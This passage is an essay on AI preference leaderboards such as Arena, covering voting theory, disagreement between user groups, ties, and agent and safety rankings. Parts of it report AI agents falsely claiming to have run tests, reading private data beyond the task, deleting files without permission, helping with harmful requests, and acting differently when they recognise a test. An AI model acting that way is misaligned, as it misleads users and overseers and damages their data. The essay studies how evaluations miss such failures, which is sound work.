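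Developers could avoid some of these disputes by asking people what they want before they start. A pupil could tell the assistant whether he wants to learn the method or just get the answer, and the developer could judge the assistant by that choice. If he chose the answer and later failed the exam, he would have no complaint about the assistant, but his teacher might still object to it giving him the answer.

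## One ranking for many users and many tasks

A pupil who only wants the answer and a pupil who wants to learn the method can prefer different assistants even when both judge carefully. If both vote on Arena, their votes are combined into one ranking. This does little harm when voters want much the same thing and differ only through carelessness or chance, but otherwise a single ranking can hide the disagreement or settle it in favour of the larger group.

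### Three groups that disagree in a circle

Suppose that three equally large groups of users rank models A, B and C like this:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A wins two thirds of its battles with B. Likewise, B wins two thirds against C, and C wins two thirds against A, forming what economists call a Condorcet cycle.

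If model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, no set of scores can match those results. On the Elo-like scale, a win rate of two thirds corresponds to a lead of 120 points, and A can't be 120 points above B, B 120 above C, and C 120 above A. Since each model wins half of its battles overall, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score.

The tie is fair, because no model has a better claim to first place than the others. But every user has a clear favourite, and a reader who sees the tie would probably conclude that it hardly matters which model she uses. More votes would not break the tie. If enough people had voted on each pair directly, Arena could detect the circle by comparing each pair's predicted win rate (50% here) with its actual one (67%).

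### A small gain for many and a large loss for some

In the earlier example of 100 users, 60 find A better than B by 1 unit and 40 find it worse by 5. A leads by about 70 points, and would lead by the same amount if those 40 users each found A worse by only 0.1 units.

Votes can partly reflect how strongly people feel if those who hardly care vote almost at random. Suppose users choose according to the Boltzmann formula, with β = 1. The 60 then choose A only 73% of the time, while the 40 choose B more than 99% of the time. A's overall share falls to 44%, and B leads by about 41 Elo points. But this effect soon reaches its limit, because someone who already votes for B 99% of the time can hardly vote for it more often, even if A harms her ten times as much.

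Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical company that trains an assistant for American college applicants on its customers' choices. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The assistant learns to mention the grant less often. Most users get slightly better answers, but poorer students lose information they need to work out whether they can afford college.

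### Why the result is a Borda count

The customer's income in this example is *hidden context*, Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. They proved that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to such choices ranks the options by *Borda count*. In this voting rule, each voter ranks all the options, and an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. Ranking the options by their average win rate against the others gives the same order.

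This is because, at the best fit, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model equals the number it actually had. If all the models face the same opponents equally often, a model with more wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and an equal chance of comparing any two options. It covers only the order of the scores, not the distances between them.

A Borda count can reverse the order of two models when a third joins. Suppose that model C is slightly worse than B for all 100 users but still better than A for the 40 whom A serves badly. The 60 now rank the models A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A:

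| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

Before C was added, A led B by 70 points. With C included and equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B about 53 points above A, even though A still beats each of the others directly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can also fail to rank such an option first.

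B is arguably the better choice here, since A harms a large minority. But B won the Borda count only because the minority ranked C between B and A. If C had been a slightly worse version of A, A would have had 160 points and B 80, even though the users and the harm would have been the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the table's example, the 60 could restore A to first place by claiming to prefer C to B. Blind voting makes this difficult on Arena, but an annotator who wants an assistant to favour certain content can recognise it in the answers.

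The Borda result only approximates what happens in training. An election has a fixed set of candidates, whereas an assistant can write countless answers, few of which are ever compared with each other. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that the model changes as developers collect data.

Ratings would preserve the strength of people's preferences if everyone used the same scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to ratings by least squares recovers each option's average value. In the original example, B would score 1.4 units higher per user. But a difference that one person rates as 5 units may be 2 units to another, and even one person's ratings can be inconsistent, as with the participant who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100.

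Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should instead estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide range as a warning that people disagree about the answer or were judging it by different standards. The researchers tested this on data in which some annotators had looked for helpful answers and others for answers that did not comply with harmful requests. Their method detected the conflict without information about which annotators had which instructions. Developers still have to decide whose view should prevail.

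### Which of Arrow's conditions matter

A different formula would not remove all of these problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He showed that no such rule can meet four modest conditions at once. This is how the Bradley-Terry ranking does on each, if every pair gets the same number of votes:

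| Arrow's condition | Does the ranking meet it? |
|---|---|
| The rule gives an order whatever rankings people hold | Yes, although the order may be a tie |
| If everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B | Yes |
| The order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two | No |
| No single person decides the result | Yes |

The condition about two options, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, matters most for leaderboards. A buyer choosing between models A and B would not expect their order to depend on whether C is listed, and Arena lists hundreds of other models. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the votes well, adding a model changes the others' scores only by chance, so the effect is small. The effect becomes serious when groups of users want different things.

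The condition about a single decider doesn't matter in practice on a site with millions of votes. Unanimity hardly matters either, since users rarely all agree about two leading models. The requirement that a rule work for every possible set of rankings is more questionable. If people's rankings follow a common pattern, circles may be rare, and a rule that fails in theory may work well enough.

Another option, which *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examines, is to assign each model a probability instead of a rank. The method chooses the probabilities so that no single model would win more than half of its battles against a model drawn at random according to them. In the circle of three groups, each model gets one third. These probabilities describe the votes more accurately than a tied score does, but they are little help to someone who has to pick one assistant.

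### How much do people differ?

These examples would matter little if real users mostly agreed. The PRISM dataset, released in 2024, was an early attempt to find out by recording who expressed each preference. Its 1,500 participants made 27,172 comparisons, but 99% of these were in English. *PLURAL* (2026), which describes a newer dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries.

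*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to differ in values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. About 70% of the prompts contrasted either religious and traditional values with secular ones or economic and physical security with personal autonomy.

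In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle on both scales, but substantial numbers leaned in each direction. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. Almost all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and autonomy. Only 41% of people scored within the range the models covered.

Some of the variation between people is probably due to chance. Each person's position on a scale rests on about seven choices, so even people with identical tastes would have scored somewhat differently. The prepared answers were also meant to bring out differences in values, which ordinary answers about travel or office work might not reveal. The 41% figure is therefore better evidence that models' answers are too alike than it is of how often users disagree about the answers they usually get.

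That similarity is a problem for voting, because people can only choose between the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One user might want an answer that draws on her faith, and another might want a secular one. If every model gives a secular answer, votes can't show that anyone wanted a religious one. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

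They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether people disagree about the same answers, which is impossible with only one judge per prompt.

HUMAINE, a study by the participant-recruitment company Prolific, measured how much group differences affect a ranking. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and said which was better overall. The researchers then compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank:

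| Groups defined by | Average difference in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and first among the older group in both countries.

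Many of the lower-ranked models had almost the same score and could easily swap places, so a shift of nearly three places is smaller than it sounds. But chance is unlikely to explain why age mattered more than ethnicity or politics. The analysis pooled all the votes and split them into only three age groups, so each group's ranking should have been relatively precise. Prolific sells access to participants, so it has an interest in showing that recruitment matters. Even so, its results suggest that a general ranking identifies the best model fairly well but is less reliable for the order below it.

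### Who votes on Arena?

Little is known about the people who vote on Arena. Petrova and colleagues criticise the site for relying on anonymous visitors who choose to take part. Researchers can analyse Arena's data to see what voters ask about, but they can infer little from this about voters' age or country.

The mix of voters can decide which model leads, even when groups disagree only moderately. Suppose that 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer model M to model G. If 70% of a site's voters are young, M wins 54% of the votes and leads by about 28 points on the Elo scale. If only 30% of the wider population is young, M would win 46% of a representative vote and trail by the same margin.

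Petrova and colleagues corrected for this by weighting their results to match American and British census data. Arena would need to know its voters' characteristics to do the same. Even then, a population average would be the wrong target for some purposes, such as choosing an assistant for a law firm.

### When the questions are harder

The order of models also changes with the task. In November 2025 LMArena launched Arena Expert, a leaderboard for the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. LMArena selects these prompts by how specific they are and how deep the reasoning they require is. The selection is based on the prompts alone, so some of the "experts" may simply be people who write difficult questions.

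LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, published that December, compared 139 models' scores on general and expert prompts. This was the largest reversal it highlighted, with the win rates that the scores predict:

| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Predicted wins for Opus against Grok | 49% | 65% |

A specialist who chose between these models by the general ranking would have seen a near tie, although one was much better for her. Expert prompts are too rare to affect the general score much. A 65% win rate on 5.5% of the prompts raises a model's overall win rate by only about one percentage point.

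Models that write out reasoning before they answer tended to score higher on the expert leaderboard than on the general one, with a median gain of 15 points, while the other models had a median loss of 9. However, the version of Claude Opus 4.5 without such reasoning gained more than the version with it. All these models are now at least a year old, so their individual scores matter less than how much the ranking can change between leaderboards.

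### What a tie means

Easy questions also affect the ranking through ties. Many ranking systems treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good, as chess ratings do with a drawn game. Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (October 2025), using about 160,000 battles from three Arena datasets in which 30–40% of votes were ties.

In one study, GPT-4.1 scored the prompts of 3,000 battles between pairs of models for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely for the easiest prompts and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on the chance of a tie. For example, a strong model and a weak one will probably both answer correctly if a user asks for the capital of France.

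Tang and colleagues then left ties out when updating the models' ratings, but still tried to predict all results, including ties. On average, the predictions became 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system. With Bradley-Terry ratings on the search data, for instance, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The gain is small, but throwing away a third of the data should normally make predictions worse. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not produce a similar gain.

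How a leaderboard counts ties can have a large effect on its scores. A model with 47 wins, 34 ties and 19 losses leads by 100 points if each tie counts as half a win, and by 157 if ties are left out. A leaderboard that counts ties as half a win will therefore show smaller differences in skill if its users ask many easy questions, which tend to produce ties.

Ties can still be useful, despite Tang and colleagues' result. A user who mostly asks easy questions can learn from them that either model will meet her needs, even if one is far more capable. Ties can also mean that people had no basis for choosing. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked for an overall winner. Most of their conversations probably never tested these qualities.

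### Separate leaderboards and a ranking for each prompt

The simplest remedy is to divide the votes and rank the models separately for each task or group. Arena already does this for categories such as expert prompts. Separate leaderboards are easy to understand, and they let a programmer ignore votes on poetry.

The main limit on task-specific rankings is the number of votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.6% of Arena's prompts concern SQL, a language for querying databases. It estimates that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, which would take close to a million votes across all prompts. Arena has since passed that total, but new models still have too few votes. If the share is still 0.6%, only about 26 of the 4,255 votes behind Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in November 2026 concerned SQL.

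Ranking models separately for each group of users also leaves few votes for each comparison. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* used HUMAINE votes on 15 models, and the smallest ethnic group had cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair of models. Separate leaderboards also average over the differences within each category or group.

Frick and colleagues avoid fixed categories by training a language model to predict every model's Bradley-Terry strength on a given prompt. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. It can make predictions for a prompt that nobody has voted on because it learns from similar ones. To rank models for one user or company, they combine the predictions for that user's or company's past prompts. In tests on mathematics and Chinese prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the ranking from real votes in each category.

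The researchers also used these predictions in a *router*, which sends each prompt to the model expected to do best on it. In January 2025 they entered several versions on Arena. The best scored 1389, against 1364 for the strongest model it could choose. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of battles, which is a modest gain but required no new assistant. Routing also beat each individual model in a smaller pool on LiveBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, so the votes contained information about ability as well as taste. Arena released its own router, Max, in February 2026.

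These rankings depend on the prompt, not the person, so the religious user and the secular user who both write "I'm struggling with a loss" would get the same ranking and the same model. Their past prompts might reveal some of the difference between them, but Frick and colleagues' method learns from what people ask, not from how each person has voted. It also needs votes on a new model before it can predict where that model will do well.

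### Rankings that no large group has reason to reject

Another remedy, proposed in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), is to keep a single ranking but design it for readers who try the top few models and choose the one they like best. Every large group should then find a model it likes near the top, even if some of those models are unpopular with everyone else.

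They illustrate this with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. Another population has ten equal groups with more varied tastes. In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes on every pair, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from a to f.

In the varied population, the top three models include everyone's favourite, but in the divided population they are the three that 40% of users like least. Arena couldn't distinguish these populations from the pair results alone, however it analysed them. It would need several votes from the same person to work out which preferences go together.

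Haghtalab and colleagues use a standard called *local stability*. The top k models are stable if, for every model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three models. This is more than one third, so the top three are not stable. Moving f to second place solves the problem, because every user's favourite is then in the top two.

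To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers simulated users from a public set of Arena votes. They treated the 20 largest prompt categories as 20 types of user and gave each type its own ranking of 20 leading models. When users of the same type mostly agreed, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. It passed for top lists of every length when users of the same type varied widely, because there were no large groups to leave out. The researchers' own methods passed in every case.

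The simulation is moderate evidence that Arena's ranking can leave out a sizeable group. It assumes each user has one fixed ranking, but the same person may prefer one model for code and another for letters. The new methods also use earlier answers to choose which models to show each user next, so Arena cannot apply them directly to the votes it already has.

The mathematical guarantee is also weak. For a whole ranking, it limits the dissatisfied share to roughly 64/k instead of 1/k, so it provides no useful limit unless the list has more than 64 models. The case for using the method on a top five therefore depends on the simulations.

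Readers also could no longer take second place to mean second best for the average user, since f ranks second in the example even though most users like it least. The list would give little help to someone choosing one assistant for a whole company, because the 60% and the 40% still want opposite things.

Local stability still leaves small groups unprotected. If one user in five is a student who needs to know about the Pell Grant, the rule gives these students a claim to a place only when the list has at least six places. The rule also applies regardless of why a group wants a model. If 40% of users wanted false adverts for damaged cars, it would require a place near the top for an assistant that writes them.

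## Qualities that never enter the comparison

The person who buys the damaged car has no vote in Arena, however the votes are combined. The comparison also leaves out anything that isn't in the two answers on the screen, even when voters are careful and honest. An *unmeasured quality* is a property of an assistant that matters but does not affect the score being used.

### Work that the user never sees

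Many assistants now work as *agents*, which run commands, edit files and search the web, then tell the user what they have done. A user who judges only this last message knows little about the work behind it. Arena reports that in one week of 2026, agents on its site used a tool (such as a command or a web search) about 16.5 times per session and wrote roughly 1,000 lines of code per coding session, and few users will read all of it.

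Suppose the programmer asks two agents to repair her sales script, and both reply that it works and passes every test, but only one of them ran the tests. If both scripts work today, she has no reason to prefer the honest agent. Arena found that agents do sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A bluff may even win votes, since users would rather hear "everything is finished" than "I couldn't test the last step".

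Votes miss the misuse of private data for the same reason. A tenant might ask two agents to write a letter to her landlord and let them search her email for the address. One agent finds the address and stops searching. The other also opens messages from her doctor and stores a copy of them. The two letters could be identical. To catch the second agent, someone would have to read the log of its actions and know which ones the task required. The risk is growing as agents get access to more personal data. In October, Arena let users connect its agents to their Gmail, Google Drive and calendars (Arena, 2026).

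Harm to other people is different because the voter may know about it, as the car seller does, and still not count it. Researchers could ask the people affected, but often can't find them in advance, since nobody knows, for example, who will answer the car advert.

### Patterns across many answers

A voter normally sees one answer from each model, which is too little to judge *consistency*. An assistant could tell a tenant that she may withhold rent until her boiler works, and tell a neighbour with the same lease and the same problem that he may not. One answer must be wrong, but both tenants might be satisfied because neither sees the other's answer. Researchers have to ask the same question repeatedly to find such contradictions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, tests consistency in its Decision Index by moving or rewording the options, or negating the question, to see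 whether the model's decision stays the same.

Judging an assistant's confidence also requires many answers. An assistant is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it calls 90% certain are correct. Imagine two assistants that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first always sounds certain. The second sounds certain about 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and unsure about the other 40, of which 13 are right. The second is much more useful, because its users know which answers to check.

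A voter who sees only one question can't discover this. If both assistants are right and only the first sounds certain, she will probably choose the first. Firmness can be a poor guide in longer conversations too. Arena found that when agents push back against users, they usually sound firm but give way under further pressure.

### One bad answer in 500

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 a professor asked a Claude agent to renumber some pages, and it deleted the course syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Most people who use the same agent will never see this happen. Even if they fairly judge the answers they see, their votes may contain no information about the risk.

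A small calculation shows how little such failures affect a ranking. Take a model that would otherwise win half of its battles, and suppose that 1 in 500 of its answers has a defect that always loses the vote. Its win rate becomes:

50% × 499/500 = 49.9%

On the Elo-like scale, the change is:

400 × log₁₀(0.499/0.501) ≈ −0.7 points

Claude Fable 5's score in early September had a margin of error of 5 points and, according to IT之家, came from 27,189 votes. In that many answers, the defect would appear about 54 times and reduce the model's wins by about 27, while chance alone could raise or lower them by about 160. To lower the score by 5 points, the defect would have to appear in about 1 answer in 70.

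Arena would need about 2 million votes on this one model to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A reviewer who could recognise the defect would need only about 1,500 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Voting is far less efficient because a vote against an answer doesn't record why it lost. The 2 million figure is also a low estimate, because it assumes that every voter notices the defect. Some might miss it, just as the professor might have approved of the new page numbers before looking for the missing notes.

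A lost vote counts the same whether the answer was a little dull or destroyed a year's work. A model that gives a million answers a day and makes a mistake in 0.2% of them makes 2,000 mistakes a day. If these are misplaced commas, they hardly matter, but if they are deleted folders, they could easily outweigh a slightly better style in the other 998,000 answers.

#### Would an average do better?

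An average can reflect the size of an error as well as its frequency. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared average scores with Bradley-Terry rankings on several existing datasets. In one experiment, they ranked six methods of rewriting a text to reverse its emotional tone, then added long random strings to 5% of the outputs and ranked the methods again.

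The damaged versions fell close to the bottom on the two average scores that measured how far each output was from a correct text. The Bradley-Terry ranking stayed largely stable, even though a rate of 5% is 25 times as high as 1 in 500.

An output can't do worse than lose a comparison, so a few very bad outputs lower the win rate only slightly. Suppose a method's outputs are on average 20 characters away from the correct text and win 60% of their comparisons. Adding 1,000 random characters to 5% of them raises the average distance to 70 characters but lowers the win rate only to 57%, even if every damaged output loses.

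But a third average score, which measures the overlap between short sequences of characters, stayed about as stable as the Bradley-Terry ranking. That score has a fixed minimum, so a disastrous output can lower the average by only a limited amount. Accuracy is limited in the same way: a failure in 1 answer in 500 would lower it by at most 0.2 percentage points. Averaging therefore helps only if a very bad answer can lower the score far more than a slightly bad one.

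Levtsov and Ustalov see some advantage in the stability of paired comparisons, which can identify a strong model even if it occasionally makes bad errors. They recommend either filtering out extreme cases or using several measures. In their study, a formula decided each comparison by closeness to the correct text, so the result concerns how rankings add up errors, not how people judge them. Whether the stability is a strength depends on how much harm the errors do. A user who gets a string of random characters can ignore it and ask again, but asking again would not have recovered the professor's notes.

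### Agent Arena

Arena has itself moved beyond votes between two answers. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models by what happens while people use them as agents for their own work. It started with five signals:

| Signal | What Arena records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" | User |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbers explicit complaints | User |
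| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | User |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needs after one of its commands fails | Log |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tries to use a tool that does not exist | Log |

The site assigns a model to each session at random. If users chose for themselves, they might save the strongest model for their hardest tasks, which would make it look worse than it is. With random assignment, every model gets a similar mixture of people and tasks, so Arena can attribute lasting differences in the results to the models. For each signal, it estimates:

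effect of a model = average result with that model − average result with a model drawn at random

If 66% of tasks succeed with one model and the average across all models is 60%, that model's effect is 6 percentage points. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, then averages the effects across the signals. In its August table, based on about 1.8 million sessions with 49 models, Claude Opus 5 had a combined effect of +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol had +10.86% (Arena, 2026).

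These signals improve on a vote because a user who has tried the agent's spreadsheet and asked for two corrections knows more than someone who has just read two answers. But three of the five signals depend on the user's reaction. If an agent falsely reports that it has tested a script, a user who believes it may approve the task and thank the agent, which raises two of those signals. Random assignment makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't help users see what the agent did.

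The other two signals come from the log and measure competence more than honesty or care. An agent could recover quickly from every failed command, call only real tools, and still read the tenant's medical messages.

On 18 November, Arena introduced the Agent Arena Index to make the scores clearer and more useful. It now publishes separate indexes for office work, coding and chat. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) uses four signals: task completion, praise vs. complaint, steerability and the reliability of the agent's commands. It no longer includes tool hallucination.

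The new index also shows how much a combined score can differ from its parts. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 158 more than Claude Sonnet 5.5. But on task completion alone, Sonnet 5.5 was first with 1,346 points and Fable 5.2 second with 1,338. Fable 5.2's lead came entirely from the other three signals. A company that cares only about finished tasks would have little reason to choose Fable 5.2, especially as its median cost per task was $33.11, against $8.38 for Sonnet 5.5.

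### The Alignment Index

In October 2026 Arena also began ranking models by their conduct. Its Alignment Index compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. The failures include agents deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks they never ran. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Arena reports that newer generations behave better than older ones, but that even the leading models fail in ways that matter.

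The Coding Index is a rough check on whether users' approval tracks this conduct, since it relies partly on their reactions. Claude Opus 5.5 did well on both conduct and coding, ranking second on the index in November. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked only thirteenth and no Grok model made the top 15, so the index gave users little indication that GPT-6.1 Sol and the Grok model were among the best behaved.

This is weak evidence that approval and conduct diverge, because several of the entries above GPT-6.1 Sol were newer models whose scores Arena released after October, and the Coding Index covers only one kind of work. A better test would compare sessions with the same model. If users approved just as often when the agent had falsely claimed to have run a check, their approval would not reflect that failure.

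Real sessions are good evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use, but they contain few examples of any rare failure. If 90,000 sessions are divided equally among the models, each model gets about 3,300. A model that fails in 1 session in 500 would then fail about seven times, and a model that fails half as often would fail about three times. Those counts are enough to show that both models have the problem, but too small to show reliably which is worse.

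Researchers can get more examples by creating situations where a failure is likely. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) presents 904 such scenarios. Human raters checked them for realism. Some give the model conflicting instructions or simulated tools, and others put it under increasing pressure over several messages. The scenarios cover honesty, safety, manipulation, robustness, willingness to accept correction, and *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing aims that the developer or user would reject.

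A model may behave better in a staged test if it recognises the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and describes three kinds of evidence the company uses, each with its own limits. OpenAI runs fixed tests for known risks, monitors models during training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. None of these methods depends on a user's preference between two answers.

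### Dangerous requests

On 3 December 2026, Arena published a preview of a safety leaderboard for requests that would harm other people, such as asking an agent to help with fraud. It covers 15 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, Arena drew on 180,000 real conversations to select 735 requests that a model should refuse. It gave each request to each model five times in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and used other models to judge whether the tested model had helped.

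The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but they complied at least once in five attempts with 28.8% of the requests. A single attempt would therefore have missed about half of the requests that a model sometimes helps with. If every run had carried an independent 15% chance of compliance, the models would have complied at least once with 56% of the requests. The real figure is much lower because compliance was concentrated in certain requests and models.

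In 29.5% of cases, the agent took some action before refusing. Someone who read only the final message would have seen a refusal and might have voted for it as the responsible answer.

The averages don't describe ordinary use, because Arena deliberately chose requests that models should refuse. Nobody rephrased a request after a refusal, though doing so might have raised the rate of compliance. The preview also leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it can't show whether they are safer.

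### Why data cannot choose the weights

With scores for preference and for conduct, it is tempting to combine them. A *composite score* is one number made by weighting and adding several separate measurements. Suppose that models A and B have these scores out of 100:

| Model | Preference | Conduct | Composite with conduct at 25% | Composite with conduct at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 72.5 | 65 |
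| B | 70 | 75 | 71.25 | 72.5 |

A leads if conduct counts for 25%, and B leads if it counts for 50%. They tie when the weight on conduct is 2/7, or about 29%. Only this weight differs between the last two columns. More votes and sessions would make the 80 and the 50 more precise, but would not show how much a point of conduct should count relative to a point of preference.

Researchers can fit weights to an outcome, as Gan and colleagues did when they weighted benchmark questions to predict satisfaction with speech assistants. But in doing so they have already decided that the outcome is what matters. If the outcome is users' satisfaction, secretly reading someone's medical messages will get a weight close to zero, because the users don't know it happened.

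A survey could ask people directly how much they care about conduct, which would be more useful than a developer's guess. Someone would still have to decide whose answers count. The car seller and the buyer would probably want honesty weighted differently, and a survey of users alone would include only the seller.

Data can narrow the choice by showing how often each failure happens and how long it takes to repair. If an agent deletes files in 1 task in 500 and recovering them takes five hours, recovery adds an average of 36 seconds per task, which a company can compare with the time the agent saves. Loss of privacy and harm to a stranger who never agreed to the risk can't be converted into time this way.

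The effect of a weight also depends on the scale. If a site rescales each measure so that the better model gets 100 and the worse one 0, A has 100 for preference and 0 for conduct, and B has the reverse. The models then tie when conduct has a weight of 50% instead of 29%. Two sites that use different scales could therefore both give conduct a weight of 40% and rank different models first.

Weighting signals equally is also a choice. Arena's original agent leaderboard averaged its five signals, so calling a nonexistent tool counted as much as failing a task. The 25% weight on Arena's factuality leaderboard is a similar judgement.

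### Profiles and minimum standards

A composite score can also look respectable when a model fails completely on one dimension. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an index with four dimensions, derived partly from the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The model GLM-5 scored 73, 96, 0 and 82, and its average of 63 earned the grade "Fair". A model with 63 on every dimension would have received the same grade, although few buyers would consider the two equivalent.

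One alternative is to publish a *profile*, which keeps the scores separate. Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists accuracy, reliability and safety in separate columns for agents that handle simulated airline customer-service tasks. The agent ranked fifth for safety completed 59.2% of its tasks correctly, and the one ranked seventh completed 73.8%. An airline can see this trade-off and decide how to weigh safety against accuracy, whereas a single score would have a weighting built in.

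Even a profile usually contains some weighting. The overall safety scores on Princeton HAL's page appear to combine how often an agent breaks rules with how serious the breaches are. The agents in sixth and seventh place both score 0.93, but the sixth breaks rules slightly more often, while the seventh's breaches are slightly more serious. Readers can see this difference because the page also publishes the separate parts of the score.

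Profiles take more effort to read. Someone who wants help with a letter may not want to study six columns, and a company that compares 69 agents needs some way to shorten the list. Without choosing any weights, the company can safely drop any agent that is worse than another on every measure. In the example above, though, this rule eliminates neither A nor B, because neither is worse on both measures.

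A *minimum threshold* is stricter. A company could reject any model with a conduct score below 60 and choose the one that users prefer from the rest. This would rule out A, however high its preference score. A minimum of 50 on each of EuroSafeAI's dimensions would likewise rule out GLM-5, regardless of its average.

Someone has to choose each threshold, and scores near it can differ by chance. If the threshold is 60, a model that scores 59 fails and one that scores 60 passes, even if they are equally good. Strict limits on rare failures also take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that an agent deletes the wrong files in fewer than 1 in 500 tasks, a company would need to watch about 1,500 realistic tasks without seeing it happen once.

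Thresholds make the most sense for failures that users can't see or can't undo. An agent with access to a professor's files should have to meet a threshold before anyone asks whether people enjoy working with it. For an assistant that only drafts letters, a profile is probably enough, since the user can read the whole letter before sending it.

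## What happens when votes become the target

A company that sets a minimum standard for conduct is choosing among existing models. Developers also read the rankings, and they build their next models to do well on them. A score can work for choosing a model but fail as a target for building one.

A 50-word vocabulary test is a fair guide to how many words a pupil knows. If the school hands out the words a week early, pupils will learn them, and their scores will rise but will be a poor guide to the rest of their vocabulary. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

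### A small model of effort

Suppose that a developer has one unit of effort to divide between a visible quality, v, such as a clear layout, and a hidden quality, h, such as getting facts right that users can't check. Extra effort on either quality brings smaller and smaller returns, and voters notice only the visible one:

Users' gain = √v + √h

Voted score = √v

| Effort on v | Effort on h | Voted score | Users' gain |
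|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Moving all the effort to the visible quality raises the voted score by 41% and lowers users' gain by 29%.

The votes rank developers correctly when nobody is targeting them. If every developer splits its effort evenly, its voted score is always half of its users' gain, so a developer with 1.5 units of effort scores 0.87 and beats one with a single unit, which scores 0.71. But if the smaller developer puts all its effort into v, it scores 1 and takes first place, even though its users gain 1 and the larger developer's users gain 1.73.

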